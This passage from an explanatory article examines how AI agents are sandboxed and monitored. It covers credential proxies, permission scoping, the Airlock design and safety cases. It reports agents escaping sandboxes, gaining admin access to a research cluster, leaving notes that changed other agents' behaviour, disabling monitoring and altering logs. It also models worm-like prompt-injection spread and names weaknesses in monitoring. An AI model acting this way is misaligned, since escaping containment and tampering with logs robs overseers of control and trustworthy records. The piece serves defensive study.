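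Environmental controls can also let an agent use a credential without having it. Willison describes Deno Sandbox, a commercial product that gives the code inside it a meaningless placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential, but only in requests to an approved address. If the agent leaks the placeholder, an outsider gains nothing from it.

Limiting which services an agent can reach doesn't limit what it does with them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent whose permissions restricted which booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition. If an agent delegates part of its task, the second agent's permissions should be narrower than the first's.

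### Where sandboxes are weak

Anthropic concludes that developers should be wary of isolation software they write themselves. Across its products, established components such as hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) held, but its own network proxy failed in the Claude Cowork leak. The advice is sensible, since attackers have tested the established components for years. But the leak, the main example, supports the advice less than it seems to, because a well-tested proxy with the same whitelist would also have let the files out.

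Established components may not be enough either, if the agent is good at breaking into computers. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. Even harmless features, such as a display, gave it more to attack. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience, because Anthropic described ordinary products, while Trail of Bits tested a model built for cyber work. The UK's AISI has also published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

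Others blame poor construction rather than capable models. Willison quotes the security expert Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped as OpenAI's agents did, and that the escape is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. The chief executive of Coder makes a similar case in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. He recommends a public scoring system that rates the strength of each limit from 0 to 4:

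- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that the agent's software has to cooperate, as when a setting inside the sandbox directs traffic to a proxy.
- 2 means that software enforces the limit and the agent can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it.
- 3 means that the core of the operating system enforces it, and nobody can lift it once it applies.
- 4 means that the limit is part of the system's structure.

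A scale like this is useful because vendors call all of these "sandboxes". But it rates how a limit is meant to work, so a limit that scores 3 can still have a bug.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies often install security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but this software can't inspect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't equivalent to live monitoring. An agent inside a strong sandbox could therefore spend hours looking for a way out without triggering the company's usual security alerts.

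Secrecy about sandboxes is another problem. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that companies have reason not to publish how their sandboxes work, but that the more people examine a system, the more flaws they find. Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can check at least that one.

Disconnecting the machine avoids reliance on a network filter. In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to do this by default with models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), they also propose an international body to set containment standards and ask for public records of failures. A model that has to stay connected should have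 fewer permissions the less well people can predict its behaviour. Disconnection is a reasonable default for tests, because developers can copy the packages they need beforehand, but it would make many everyday agents useless.

### Matthew Green on separate sandboxes

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (30 September 2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, examines the recent escapes and criticises OpenAI's security. When the company rebuilt its package service in July, it left in place a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

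Green also describes a danger that better maintenance would only partly remove. Notes that agents left in the package service changed what other agents did. He compares this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Personal assistants that read the same email, chat and shared documents could spread harmful instructions in the same way, even if each runs in its own sandbox. OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though Green knows of no case outside a test.

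A simple model shows how the different safeguards would affect such a worm. Suppose each compromised agent's message reaches k other agents, and each of them follows it with probability q. The worm keeps spreading only if every compromised agent compromises more than one other on average:

kq > 1

At the 0.1% success rate measured for single prompt-injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.7, each message would have to reach more than 1,000 agents for more than one to follow it on average. If an attacker could refine the message until 5% of agents followed it, reaching about 20 would be enough. Training and filters lower the share of agents that follow a message (q), while limits on shared services lower the number it reaches (k), so their effects multiply. Keeping agents in separate sandboxes does not lower k if they all read the same documents.

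### Airlock

Many sandboxes depend on the operating system or hypervisor of the machine that hosts them, so an agent that takes over the host can change its own limits. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes a design that should withstand such a takeover. It uses two confidential virtual machines, and the processor protects each one's memory from the other and from the host. The agent runs in one, which has no usable network connection or disk of its own. The other, the Airlock machine, handles all the agent's files and connections.

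If the coding agent needed to download a library, the process would go as follows:

1. The agent tries to open a connection, and a small program in its machine passes the request to the Airlock machine.
2. Software there checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
3. For a new encrypted web connection, the Airlock machine first records the request in an outside ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
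4. The Airlock machine opens the connection itself and adds any password the request needs. The agent has only a fake one.

An agent that had taken over its whole machine, including the operating system, could send any request in the first step. The request would still have to pass the policy check, and the agent couldn't erase the ledger. If the agent then broke into the Airlock machine too, the limits would fail, but earlier ledger entries would survive, except for some activity in the last few seconds before the break-in.

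The ledger also restores some of the visibility that isolation removes. It records connections and file operations but not the agent's internal calculations, so investigators could tell that the agent opened a file but not why.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured the design's speed on 12 agent tasks, running each six times. The average task took 85.7 seconds in one virtual machine with ordinary sandboxing and 91.4 seconds with Airlock. Adding the ledger raised this to 95.0 seconds, about 11% more than without Airlock. The delay is small because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model. Large transfers slowed down more because the link between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than a link within one machine.

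These figures are approximate because no commercial processor yet had the Arm security features that the design needs, and the researchers had to imitate them in software on a development board. The researchers measured speed, not resistance to attack. They based their security claims on an analysis of the design, and no published test has tried it against a capable agent.

That analysis assumes the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine work correctly. The prototype adds about 12,600 lines of new code, roughly three-quarters of it in these trusted parts, so Anthropic's warning about custom components also applies. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent working with a compromised host could still leak information through the timing of its actions.

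The most important exclusion is misuse of permitted services. If the package service that OpenAI's agents attacked had been on Airlock's list, the Airlock machine would have forwarded their requests, including their notes to one another. Airlock would still have protected the passwords it held and recorded the connections. It makes a whitelist much harder to evade, but the whitelist still has to contain the right services.

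### The claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and co-authors use the halting problem to argue that no sandbox could ever be good enough for the most capable systems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. For any program T that only does calculations, and any input, someone could write a new program that runs T on that input and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T stops, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether T stops. Alfonseca and co-authors conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because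 it could run any program at all.

The proof is sound, but like Rice's theorem it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. Developers may still be able to prove that one particular program is safe. The proof doesn't depend on the program being intelligent, so it also applies to ordinary software, which people run in sandboxes every day.

Many limits don't require predicting what a program will do. An operator can switch a program off after an hour without knowing whether it would have stopped by itself, and a machine without a network connection can't send email, whatever program it runs. Moon and Varshney's containment verification likewise proves a property of the program around the model that holds whatever the model requests. A superintelligent agent might still find a flaw in the limits or do harm through its permitted outputs, for example by giving people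 subtly bad advice. These dangers are serious, but the halting problem doesn't show that they are unavoidable.

### Safety cases that cover several layers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that safety cases for its models should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. The open letter on disconnecting models also calls for alignment research and stronger isolation.

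Training, sandboxing and monitoring should be assessed together, because the evidence for one often depends on another. Suppose training reduces escape attempts to one task in 1,000, the sandbox fails in one attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected escape per million tasks. But an agent that can break out of a sandbox may also be able to interfere with the monitoring. Abdollahi and colleagues note that audits after the recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and altered logs. If such interference causes monitoring to miss nine escapes in ten, the rate rises to nine per million.

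A developer who tested the monitor only on agents inside the sandbox would not have found this out. The safety case therefore needs a test that starts with an agent already outside the sandbox and controlling the host machine, and measures how often the monitor still detects it.
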